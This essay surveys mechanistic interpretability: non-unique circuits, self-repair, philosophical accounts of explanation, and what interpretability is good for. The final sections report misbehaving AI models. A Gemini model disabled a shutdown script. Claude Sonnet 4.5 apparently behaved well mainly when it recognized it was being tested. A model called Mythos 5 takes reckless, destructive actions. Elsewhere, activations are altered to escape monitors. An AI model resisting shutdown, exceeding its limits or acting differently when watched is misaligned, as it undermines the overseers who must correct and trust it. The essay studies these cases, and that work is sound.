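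From those 11, Chen's team extracted a chain of just three connections, running from the input to the first block of neurons, then to an attention head near the end of the model, and then to the output. The chain alone was 86.7% accurate. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. If the connections mattered only as a chain, removing one would do as much damage as removing two, so other routes through the model must be involved.

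Removing all three connections from the circuits found earlier reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers banned the three connections from new searches, they found no circuit more than 80% accurate on the whole task. But they still found good circuits without them for each of the two name orders separately. Whether the three connections are essential therefore depends on whether the two name orders count as one task or two.

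### A theorem about low overlap

Chen and colleagues also give a theorem about how such circuits can coexist. It leaves out the model's normalization steps and assumes that each connection adds its own contribution to the scores of the possible answers, at least approximately. It also assumes that the full model's answer always scores at least *γ* higher than any other, and that restricting the model to a circuit changes each score by at most *δ*, which is less than *γ*/2. Under these conditions, the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. For example, if the lead is 3 and no score changes by more than 1, the top score can fall by 1 and another can rise by 1, leaving a lead of 1.

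The theorem also assumes that two sets of connections exist with little overlap and nearly equal total contributions. This assumption already contains most of what needed explaining. The researchers argue that a large model has so many possible sets of connections that some very different ones must add up to almost the same total. That is plausible, but a set that reaches the right total by coincidence need not play any special role in the intact model. The assumption that contributions simply add up is also a strong one for circuits that leave out 96% of a model's connections.

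### Self-repair

Researchers knew about redundancy in language models before these studies. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 that do little until someone ablates the main ones, and then take over much of their function. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues similarly reported that later components compensate for the loss of an important attention head or layer. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

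Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the correct name's lead, and a backup head adds 2.5, but only when the main head is missing. Ablating the main head reduces the lead by only 0.5, and ablating the backup changes nothing. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although ablating both reduces the lead by 3.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because running a circuit alone means ablating everything outside it, perhaps including the main heads. A circuit made of backups could then pass the test even though it does little in the intact model. Chen and colleagues say their circuits differ from backups because they are active during normal operation, but a circuit's accuracy in isolation cannot establish this.

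Redundancy also makes a search sensitive to arbitrary choices. If either of two parts can do the job, ACDC can delete whichever it reaches first and then has to keep the other. Chen's team changed the order in which ACDC checked the heads within each layer, an order that doesn't affect what the model computes. Of the 608 connections that appeared in any of the resulting circuits, only 174 appeared in all of them.

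Repeated searches can find different circuits either because the network is redundant or because the search is noisy. Researchers can tell these apart by ablating the suspected alternatives separately and then together. If the parts are redundant, removing any one of them hurts performance little, but removing them all hurts it a lot. If removing them all does no damage, they probably did not matter.

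### Every subset of twelve neurons

The number of combinations to ablate doubles with each added part, so this check is practical only for small groups. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. It followed a demonstration by the company Goodfire in which removing 18 neurons changed a language model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

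Yavuz asked three small language models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Fewer than 12 were usually enough. For the *Lion King* question, one model needed four, another seven and the third eight.

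In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Both subsets could still belong to one mechanism, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. If the correct answer leads by 3 and each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1, any four neurons are enough to reverse it. The 12 neurons then split into three groups that can each do so, even though there is only one sum. If the lead is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the data, and the study is small.

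Another of his experiments shows how a causal test can mislead. When a model answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 of its neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons apparently supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all the questions, and the experiment gave no evidence that they held information about any particular city.

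### Consistent or specific

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found the same kind of problem on a larger scale. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, building one set from whole attention heads and blocks of neurons and another from individual neurons. They then tested whether the circuits were consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does.

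| Measurement | Heads and blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next. Circuits made of attention heads and blocks of neurons were consistent across examples but hardly specific, because they included many of the same blocks whatever the task. In one model, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were blocks of neurons. So a core that recurs in every search may consist largely of parts that the model needs for almost any task. This worry applies less to the core in the copying experiments, because it contains heads whose attention patterns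 suit copying.

The table gives results for one search method. A second method showed a weaker version of the same contrast, but it found quite different circuits. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, whereas the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

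### What stricter tests and simplicity can remove

Better tests would rule out many of these extra explanations. Interchange interventions can eliminate some of the XOR interpretations, edge-level tests can reveal incomplete circuits, and activations from similar questions can reveal neurons that carry no specific information. Repeating a search and keeping only the connections found in most runs removes some of the noise.

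Circuits also overlap more when they have to reproduce more of the model's output. Chen and colleagues searched for circuits with a method called Edge Pruning. When the circuits only had to produce the right name, the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.06. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 0.34, which is still far from identical. Some of the circuits that agreed on the name must therefore have differed in the rest of their output.

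Another remedy is to prefer the simplest circuit, which removes unnecessary parts. Méloux and colleagues report that this did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation that is otherwise quite different. Which circuit is simplest also depends on how accurate it must be. In GPT-2, three connections are enough for 86.7% accuracy, but the smallest circuit that usually works may leave out other routes that the intact model also uses.

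No test can provide a reason to prefer one exact duplicate over another. Suppose the first XOR network had a second copy of *p*, called *p*′, and its output neuron were 1 when *p* + *p*′ − 2*q* exceeded 0.5. The network would still compute XOR if it lost either copy. The circuit with *p* and the circuit with *p*′ are equally simple and accurate, and any intervention on one copy affects the output in the same way as the same intervention on the other. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a justification for what an explanation leaves out. Only an account with both copies would meet this requirement, because each circuit omits a copy that affects the output in the same way as the one it includes.

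## Whether a functional account unifies or only restates

When one small network has thousands of valid explanations, a single account that covered them all would be much simpler. "It computes XOR" covers them all, but so does the trivial statement "it gives the outputs that it gives". Unification therefore has to require more than being true of every case, and philosophers of science have tried to work out what else it requires.

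### Fewer facts and fewer patterns

In "Explanation and Scientific Understanding" (1974), Michael Friedman argued that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts people must accept without explanation. Physicists once had separate laws for how a gas's pressure changes with its volume and for how fast it diffuses. Both follow if a gas consists of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics, so physicists now have to accept fewer facts without explanation.

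Counting facts is hard, because anyone can turn two laws into one by joining them with "and". In "Explanatory Unification" (1981) and a longer essay in 1989, Philip Kitcher instead counted argument patterns, which are templates with blanks and instructions for filling them in. For example, a physicist can explain the path of a comet or a cannonball by adding up the forces on it, dividing the total by its mass to get the acceleration, and calculating the path from that. For Kitcher, the best explanations belong to the set of patterns that yields the most conclusions from the fewest and most stringent patterns. A pattern is stringent if it strictly limits what can go in the blanks and how the argument proceeds.

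Without stringency, unification would be too easy. One of Kitcher's examples of what he called spurious unification is an argument of the form "God wants *P* to be true, and whatever God wants to be true is true, so *P* is true". Any sentence can replace *P*, so the pattern can be used to derive any falsehood as easily as any truth.

A bare functional account of a network follows a similar pattern: "This network computes *f*, and a network that computes *f* responds to *x* with *f*(*x*), so this network responds to *x* with *f*(*x*)." Any function can replace *f*, so the pattern covers every network. If *f* is addition, the account excludes networks that multiply but still covers every network that adds correctly.

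The description "it adds modulo 59" unifies the facts about a network's outputs by replacing 3,481 separate facts with one, which is progress by Friedman's standard. But it doesn't reduce the number of facts about mechanisms, so someone who had one account of the Clock and another of the Pizza would still need both.

### Leaving out what makes no difference

A different argument for functional accounts is that mechanistic ones contain irrelevant detail. In "Mental Causation" (1992), Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a scarlet triangle but would also have pecked at a crimson one, so the best cause to cite is that the triangle was red, not that it was scarlet. Yablo called such a cause proportional to its effect, because it includes enough to produce the effect and leaves out whatever makes no difference. James Woodward later developed the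 idea in terms of interventions. In his version, a well-chosen cause captures the changes that would alter the effect and leaves out those that would not.

By this standard, the best explanation of why a network answers 31 is that its inputs sum to 31. The inputs may have been 16 and 15, but 30 and 1 would have produced the same answer. The answer would also be the same whether the network used the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

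The mechanism does make a difference to other effects. In the Pizza, how far the winning answer leads depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle, so the sum alone can't explain it. The mechanism also matters when a researcher interferes with a network. If a researcher holds neuron *q* at 0 in the first XOR network and enters (1, 1), the network outputs 1. "Exactly one input is 1" can't explain this, because both inputs are 1. Proportionality therefore favours a functional account of how the answer depends on the inputs, but a mechanistic account of how it depends on the network's parts.

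### One computation in many circuits

Philosophers of neuroscience have had a similar dispute about canonical neural computations, operations that many brain circuits perform by different biological means. Matteo Carandini and David Heeger proposed in 2012 that the brain relies on a toolbox of these operations. Chirimuuta (2013), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues that citing such a computation can explain what a circuit does without describing its mechanism.

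Her main example is normalization. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to a bar at one particular angle, such as a vertical one. If a horizontal bar appears on top of the vertical one, the neuron's response drops, even though its own input from the eye should be the same. Heeger explained this in 1992 with a model in which the activity of nearby neurons reduces each neuron's response:

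response = *E* / (*σ*² + Σ*E*).

Here *E* is the neuron's own excitation, Σ*E* is the total for the local population, and *σ*² is a constant. Suppose *E* and *σ*² are both 10 and the neighbours are silent. The response is 10/20, or 0.5. If the horizontal bar adds 20 to the neighbours' excitation, the response falls to 10/40, or 0.25.

At first, neuroscientists looked for the mechanism behind the equation. In 1994, Carandini and Heeger suggested a particular kind of inhibition between neurons, but blocking inhibition with a drug did not eliminate the effect. Researchers kept the equation and have since used it to describe the retina, hearing, attention and invertebrates' sense of smell. There is good evidence that the mechanism varies from one system to another.

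Chirimuuta criticizes Kaplan and Craver's demand that a model's variables correspond to parts or features of the mechanism. She takes Kaplan to assume that adding accurate detail makes an explanation better, other things being equal. She argues that for normalization, more detail would make the explanation worse, because describing each circuit would miss what the circuits have in common.

She also has to show that the equation explains something and does not merely fit the data. She argues that it is part of an explanation of why the circuits behave as they do. Neighbouring parts of a natural image tend to be alike, so neurons that respond to them independently would send much of the same information twice. Simulations by Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed that normalization reduces this overlap in early vision and hearing. This kind of explanation also has implications for other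 circumstances. If natural images had different statistics, for example, the best way to reduce the overlap would be different too.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded in *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* (2017) that this argument rests on a misunderstanding of the scope of mechanistic explanation. His main example, as Dewhurst (2018) describes it in a review of the collection *Explanation and Integration in Mind and Brain Science*, is that birds and mammals perform similar computations to locate sounds but use quite different mechanisms. Neuroscientists now understand both mechanisms fairly well. A separate model of each can meet the mechanist standard, so multiple realization shows only that there are two mechanistic explanations to find.

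Craver denies that he believes more detail is always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that researchers often have good practical reasons to leave details out. That is a weaker claim than Chirimuuta's, which is that leaving out details can improve an explanation in principle, even for someone who could cope with them all.

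Kaplan is right that a shared computation doesn't prevent anyone from explaining each circuit mechanistically. But models of the owl and gerbil circuits, however detailed, would not explain why two different mechanisms came to perform similar computations. Chirimuuta's kind of explanation addresses that question. It assumes that some process, such as evolution or learning, tends to produce efficient circuits, and she leaves others to specify that process.

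Physicists sometimes have a stronger argument that details don't matter. The philosopher Robert Batterman describes how they can derive mathematically that very different materials behave alike near a phase transition. Ross argues that one mathematical model in neuroscience explains in this way, but Chirimuuta acknowledges that no such derivation exists for normalization.

Other philosophers have tried to fit abstract computations into the mechanist view. Fuentes argues in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms* that an algorithm can itself be a mechanism if its parts are components that many physical systems share, such as logic gates. Such explanations are meant to cover as many phenomena as possible with as few types of component as possible, which is close to Kitcher's ideal. Fuentes does not extend this account to a description of inputs and outputs alone, which gives only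 a functional property.

The two XOR networks show how much this unifies. Both consist of "and", "or" and "not" operations, so one short list of components covers them. But the operations are arranged differently, so by Fuentes's criteria the networks are different abstract mechanisms.

Cao and Yamins have also relaxed Kaplan and Craver's standard. Their version allows for abstraction and does not require a model's internal structure to match its target exactly, according to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026). Brun's *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?* compares several accounts of computational explanation, including Chirimuuta's, and concludes that many, but not all, of them can meet the same criteria as causal explanations.

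### Replace, subsume or explain the origin

People who say that a functional account unifies rival mechanisms may mean that it replaces them, subsumes them under a common algorithm, or explains why training produces mechanisms of that kind.

A functional account can replace the mechanisms only for someone who has no further questions about them, such as how the two XOR networks respond to inputs other than 0 and 1.

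A functional account can unify rival mechanisms only if it describes intermediate steps that they share. Shapiro's dilemma applies here, because mechanisms different enough to count as multiple realizations may share very little. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem and the reconciled account of the S5 networks are both attempts to find such steps.

Explaining where the solutions come from is closer to what Chirimuuta describes. This is easier for neural networks than for brains, because researchers know exactly what process produced a trained network and can sometimes prove what kind of solution that process favours. Such an explanation can hold even if the mechanisms differ, because one cause can have different results.

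### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2024) proposed a general reason for networks to converge, which they call the contravariance principle. Fewer networks of a given size can solve a hard task than an easy one, so any two that solve the hard task are more likely to be alike.

Their version was informal. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a more exact one for networks that use ReLU or a smoothed form of it. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one layer's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if their neurons match one to one, apart from differences in scale. Weak alignment allows one network to spread a variable over several neurons while the other keeps it in one.

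The theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned at two consecutive layers. Suppose the earlier layer has *d* neurons, and the task requires at least *m* of them to contribute something non-linear that the next layer uses. Then at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the layer's neurons have an individual match in the other network. If the layer has 100 neurons and the task requires 80, at least 80 of the 100 match.

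The proof relies on the sharp bend in ReLU's output where its input crosses zero. If one network's neurons were mixtures of the other's, the bends would occur at different inputs, and no linear map could make the next layers agree. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that in networks with no more neurons than a sufficiently hard task requires, weak alignment at the last layer spreads back through the earlier ones. They conclude that artificial networks and brains will probably converge.

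Some earlier findings fit the principle. XOR on four inputs is about as easy as a task can be, and two quite different networks, each with two intermediate neurons, can compute it. Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks and fewer in networks that had to compute several logic gates at once.

But most trained networks are not minimal. Bertram and colleagues' digit classifiers scored almost the same on standard measures of similarity, although their neurons were organized quite differently. The task probably left them with spare capacity. GPT-2's backup heads are another sign of it, so it is unclear how far the theorems apply to language models. The principle also predicts that solutions to a hard task will be alike, but not what they will be.

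### The largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derive the solution itself for several mathematical tasks. A network's margin on an input is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, and its overall margin is its smallest margin on any input. Larger weights can increase the margin without changing any answers, so Morwani and colleagues compare networks whose weights have the same total size.

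Training often includes a small penalty for large weights, which rewards networks that get a large margin from small weights. Colin Wei and colleagues proved that as this penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin of the best possible solution approaches the maximum. The question is then which networks have the maximum margin.

XOR is the smallest case of parity, one of the tasks. Suppose the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 or −1, and each neuron squares the weighted sum of its inputs. In a maximum-margin network, every active neuron must give both inputs weights of equal size, so it computes a multiple of either (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² or (*x*₁ − *x*₂)². The first expression is 4 when the inputs match and 0 when they differ, and the second is the reverse. The network needs both kinds of neuron to have a positive margin on every input, whereas the first XOR network described earlier used only the sum of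 its inputs and the second used only differences.

For addition modulo a prime *p*, the theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(*p* − 1) squaring neurons. In every maximum-margin solution, each neuron's weights follow waves of a single frequency, and every possible frequency appears in at least one neuron. For *p* = 59, the network must have at least 232 neurons, and there are 29 possible frequencies.

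Networks can add correctly without waves. Morwani and colleagues describe one that memorizes the answers, using two neurons for each pair of inputs (*a*, *b*). Both neurons receive two signals. The first is 1 if the first input is *a*, the second is 1 if the second input is *b*, and each is 0 otherwise. One neuron squares the sum of the signals, and the other squares their difference. A quarter of the first square minus a quarter of the second is 1 if both inputs match and 0 otherwise, so the two neurons add to the score of the memorized answer only for that pair.

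For *p* = 59, the memorizing network needs 6,962 neurons, and its margin is about 5.5 times smaller than the maximum even if its weights are scaled as favourably as possible. This explains why training would favour waves over memorized answers. Saying "it adds" does not explain that, and neither does describing the Clock or the Pizza.

The theorem has several restrictive assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer, and its neurons square their totals and have no added constants.
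- The training data include every possible pair of inputs.
- The penalty is vanishingly small and uses an unusual measure of weight size, based on the cubes of the neurons' individual sizes.
- Training finds the best possible solution.

Morwani and colleagues trained networks with *p* = 71 to test how much the theorem's assumptions matter. When the neurons and the penalty matched those assumptions, almost every neuron used a single frequency. With ReLU and a more ordinary penalty, one frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the strength of a neuron's input weights. So the main result seems to hold under some changes to the assumptions. But the theorem assumes complete training data, so it cannot explain grokking, which involves pairs the network has not seen.

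The theorem may also explain why McCracken and colleagues found about *n*/2 frequencies in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, since it predicts (*p* − 1)/2 for a closely related design. It does not explain why transformers use only a few frequencies.

The result for groups is similar. In a maximum-margin network trained on S5, each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, and all six non-trivial representations appear. The proof requires at least 1,190 neurons, and Morwani and colleagues used 2,000 in their experiment. The networks in the dispute over S5 typically had 128 neurons, and the one Chughtai and colleagues examined in detail used only two representations. The theorem therefore suggests why neurons specialize in one representation, but not why small networks prefer the standard representation or why their weights are constant on cosets.

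### Three tests

We can test whether an account unifies mechanisms or only restates their shared function by asking three questions. Could a network give all the right answers and still violate the account? Does the account predict anything that the separate accounts did not? Does it imply what would happen if someone intervened inside the network?

The first question tests how strict the account is, and an account that every correct network must satisfy fails it. The second tests whether the account offers a new explanation or only lists old ones. The third matters because interventions can distinguish mechanisms that can't be told apart by their outputs alone.

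| Account | Could a correct network violate it? | Does it make new predictions? | Does it cover internal interventions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It adds modulo 59" or "it combines shuffles" | No | No | No |
| Approximate Chinese remainder theorem | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Reconciled account of S5 networks | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the formula fits |

Bare input-output descriptions fail all three tests. They predict the outputs for untried inputs, but so does any correct account of the mechanism. They imply what happens when someone changes the inputs, but not what happens when someone changes a neuron. When applied to rival mechanisms, they only restate what the mechanisms were already known to have in common.

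The approximate Chinese remainder theorem does more than restate that the networks add correctly. The memorizing network also adds correctly, but it does not fit the account because its weights contain every frequency in equal strength instead of a few. The account also predicts that the number of frequencies grows with log *n*, which the descriptions of the Clock and the Pizza did not. This prediction held for most but not all designs.

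The functional account only partly predicts the effects of interventions. If a researcher removes the neurons for one frequency, the correct answer should lose that frequency's contribution to its lead over the other answers. But predicting which input pairs the network will then get wrong still requires the separate accounts of the Clock and the Pizza.

The reconciled account of S5 networks passes all three tests for the networks it fits. It is strict enough that many accurate networks violated it. It predicts that the correct answer leads by the same margin for every input, and it explains why networks learn one 4 × 4 representation more often than the other. Its formula specifies what each neuron computes, so a researcher can calculate the effect of replacing any neuron's activation. However, Wu and colleagues tested the formula mainly by comparing it with the weights and proving bounds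 on accuracy.

This success is narrow because the account unifies two partial descriptions of one mechanism, not two different mechanisms. Its greater stringency also reduces its coverage, especially for some groups other than S5.

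## What mechanistic interpretability is still good for

If the best unifying accounts cover only some small networks, researchers may have to explain most networks one at a time. A sceptic can argue that this makes the work hardly worth doing:

1. Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.
2. A finding about one mechanism need not hold in another network, or in the same network after further training.
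3. So knowing a network's mechanisms gives people little general understanding of networks and little control over them.

Some AI safety researchers have made a similar argument based on what they call the multiple realizability of neural computations. They cite self-repair and experiments in which a model's activations changed enough to escape monitors while its harmful behaviour stayed the same. They conclude, a little more cautiously, that such results limit how far causal explanations of a network's parts can help with safety.

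### Do the models really behave the same?

The first premise is true of the XOR networks and probably of many trained ones. But networks that behave the same on test data can behave quite differently on other inputs.

In an early demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times. Each time, they started from the same trained model and trained it further to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer.

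On ordinary test data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer to about 93% of the questions. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the two sentences share their words will predict that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

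So these models had different input-output functions, but the standard test couldn't reveal the difference. A sceptic who counts them as one behaviour with many mechanisms has overlooked a difference in behaviour that someone might have found by looking inside the models.

### Do mechanisms survive further training?

The second premise is only that a finding *need not* carry over, which is true but weak. Some mechanisms are hard to remove. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on small photographs with an added box whose position depended on the correct answer. The networks learned to rely on the box, and their accuracy fell sharply when its position was random. Networks trained without boxes were unaffected.

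The researchers then blended the weights of two networks in different proportions. In an equal blend, a weight of 2 in one network and 4 in the other becomes 3. Two networks are linearly connected if no blend has a higher error than the average of their own errors, weighted in the same proportions. Networks that relied on the box were not linearly connected to networks that relied on the picture, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match, but they could find curved paths that connected them.

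Fine-tuning often produces a network that is linearly connected to the original. Lubana and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a network's reliance on a misleading cue in place, and designed a fine-tuning method that deliberately breaks the linear connection.

By their unusual definition, two networks are mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both networks' performance intact. This definition concerns what a network responds to and not its intermediate steps, so the Clock and the Pizza could count as the same. The experiments therefore show that a network's reliance on a cue can survive more training, but the circuit that detects the cue might not.

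Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires assuming that understanding is useful only if it applies to networks in general. Someone who wants to know whether one model is safe to release needs to understand that model. How much they need to understand depends on what they want to do.

| Purpose | Is knowing the function enough? | Is one valid mechanism enough? | When is the actual and complete mechanism necessary? |
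|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour on untested inputs | Only if the network computes it on those inputs too | Often, for a useful guess | For certainty |
| Changing behaviour | Sometimes | Usually, to switch a behaviour on | To block every route to a behaviour |
| Checking for a hidden cause of good behaviour | No | No, the intact model has to use it | To rule out every hidden cause |
| Guaranteeing performance | Only if someone can test every input | Yes, if a proof bounds the effect of whatever it omits | Never strictly, but nothing can go unaccounted for |
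| Transferring findings to other networks | No | Yes, if the other network shares it | Rarely |

In the table, a valid mechanism is one that passes the accepted tests, whether or not the intact network relies on it.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Describing a network as adding correctly predicts its answer to an untested sum only if the network also adds in that case. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets, to find out whether internal evidence could help with such predictions. Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting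 rule accepts "())(", because its first three brackets include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings like "())(", most of them followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule. A small group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, although these models did not use that shortcut on familiar strings.

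The researchers then looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where more brackets have closed than opened from all other positions. In "())(", such a head would attend only to the third position, or to every position except the third. Models with a head that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. The researchers could therefore use strings on which the models behaved alike to predict a difference in their behaviour on other strings.

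But the heads did not always help carry out the rule they predicted. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This made answers fit the nesting rule less well in models with one type of tracking head, but better in models with another. The researchers suggest that the heads that hindered the rule may be side effects of learning it, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

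The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. An ablation that seems harmless on test data is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Backup components may compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but not on others.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found more support for causal evidence. They tried to predict which answers from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be correct after they changed irrelevant details of a prompt. On the names task, for instance, they used distributed alignment search to find activations that record whether the right name came first or second. They then copied these activations from a new prompt into runs on prompts the model was known to answer correctly. If the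 model then output the name in the same position as the new prompt's right name, they predicted that it would also answer the new prompt correctly.

Each method's score is how often it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With names from other languages, the model's accuracy on the task fell from 98% to 83%. The model's own confidence scored 0.767 at predicting its mistakes, and the causal method scored 0.997. In another task, the model had to judge whether a price fell within a range. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, confidence scored 0.631 and the causal method scored 0.856.

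The causal method did best in 8 of 10 such tests. It had no advantage on familiar multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where the researchers knew the mechanism only in rough outline. It also predicts only whether an answer will be right, not what a wrong answer will be.

These findings are compatible with those from the bracket models. Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers within one model, and it makes sense that activations the model uses to reach an answer would help with that. Li's team predicted which rule a whole model had learned, and a by-product of learning a rule can be a good sign of it. But this worked because the team could check how hundreds of similar models behaved on unfamiliar strings, which a company with one large model can't do.

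Neither result required a complete mechanism. But both tasks were simple enough that researchers knew in advance what kind of change to look for, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures on unfamiliar data as a significant challenge for interpretability.

### Changing behaviour

People can often change what a model does without knowing anything about its mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a Gemini model that, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to prioritise finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that the shutdown took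 priority, the model always complied.

This would work less well for a network that relies on the position of a box, because the network takes no instructions and ordinary fine-tuning may not stop it from relying on position. It helps to know what the network relies on.

Knowing one mechanism is more useful for switching a behaviour on than for switching it off. In the earlier XOR network with a duplicate neuron, the output is 1 when *p* + *p*′ − 2*q* exceeds 0.5. On the input (0, 0), all three neurons are 0, and setting *p* to 1 changes the output to 1, even if the researcher doesn't know about *p*′. On (0, 1), *p* and *p*′ are both 1 and *q* is 0. Setting *p* to 0 still leaves a total of 1, so the output stays at 1 unless the researcher also finds *p*′ and sets it to 0.

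Someone who wants to prevent a dangerous behaviour may achieve little by removing one circuit that produces it if the model has others. The case for scepticism about mechanistic interpretability is strong here, since each additional mechanism is another route to block. But the remedy is to learn about more of the mechanisms, and knowing the function alone would not show where any of them are.

### Looking for a hidden cause of good behaviour

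Developers sometimes worry that a model behaves well for the wrong reason. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had also become better at recognizing tests. It might have behaved well in general, or only when it seemed to be under evaluation, and the test results were consistent with both.

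Anthropic's researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. They then subtracted that direction while the model ran, a technique called steering, and misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports the effects in both "honeypot" scenarios and longer audits.

This was good evidence that the 0% result was misleading, and the researchers got it with a very incomplete understanding of the model. It was weaker evidence that the true rate was 8%. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, and the DeepMind team notes that it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's awareness of the test. The intervention also only partly suppressed that awareness.

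A similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 was less conclusive. Steering made the model mention less often that it might be in a test, but did not always have much effect on awareness that it left unmentioned. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that steering modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model might be more likely to assist misuse in real use than in tests. Or it might recognize misuse, even in real use, partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case the steering had disabled a safeguard that would normally work. thezvi comments that it should not be so difficult to find out which is right.

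The direction affects behaviour under both interpretations, but its role differs. Intervening on one direction can't settle which role it has. Researchers would also need to know when, in ordinary use, the model represents something as a test, and what later parts of the model do with that information.

Interpretability can also provide evidence about what a model represents when it behaves badly. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware these actions are transgressive. The actions alone don't show this, because a model that failed to register the problem could act the same way. But if the analyses show only that the activations contain this information, they don't establish that it affects what the model does.

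To check a model for problems, researchers need to find something the model uses to produce its behaviour. Showing that a circuit can produce good behaviour when run alone is not enough, because GPT-2 has circuits that pass such tests and may do little in the intact model. Finding one cause that the model uses can be enough to expose a problem, as with Sonnet 4.5, but failing to find one is little reassurance unless the search covered everything that could matter.

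### Guaranteeing performance

Testing every input is enough to guarantee the accuracy of a network with 14,400 possible inputs. Language models have far too many possible inputs for this, so a guarantee has to come from their weights. Compact proofs, like those for the S5 networks, provide one by turning an explanation of the network into a bound on its accuracy.

Such a proof doesn't have to use the only correct explanation, since two different accounts of a network could each lead to a valid guarantee. Incomplete explanations are a problem, because every unexplained part makes the bound worse. If an explanation covers 99% of a model's behaviour, the remaining 1% may still include a disaster.

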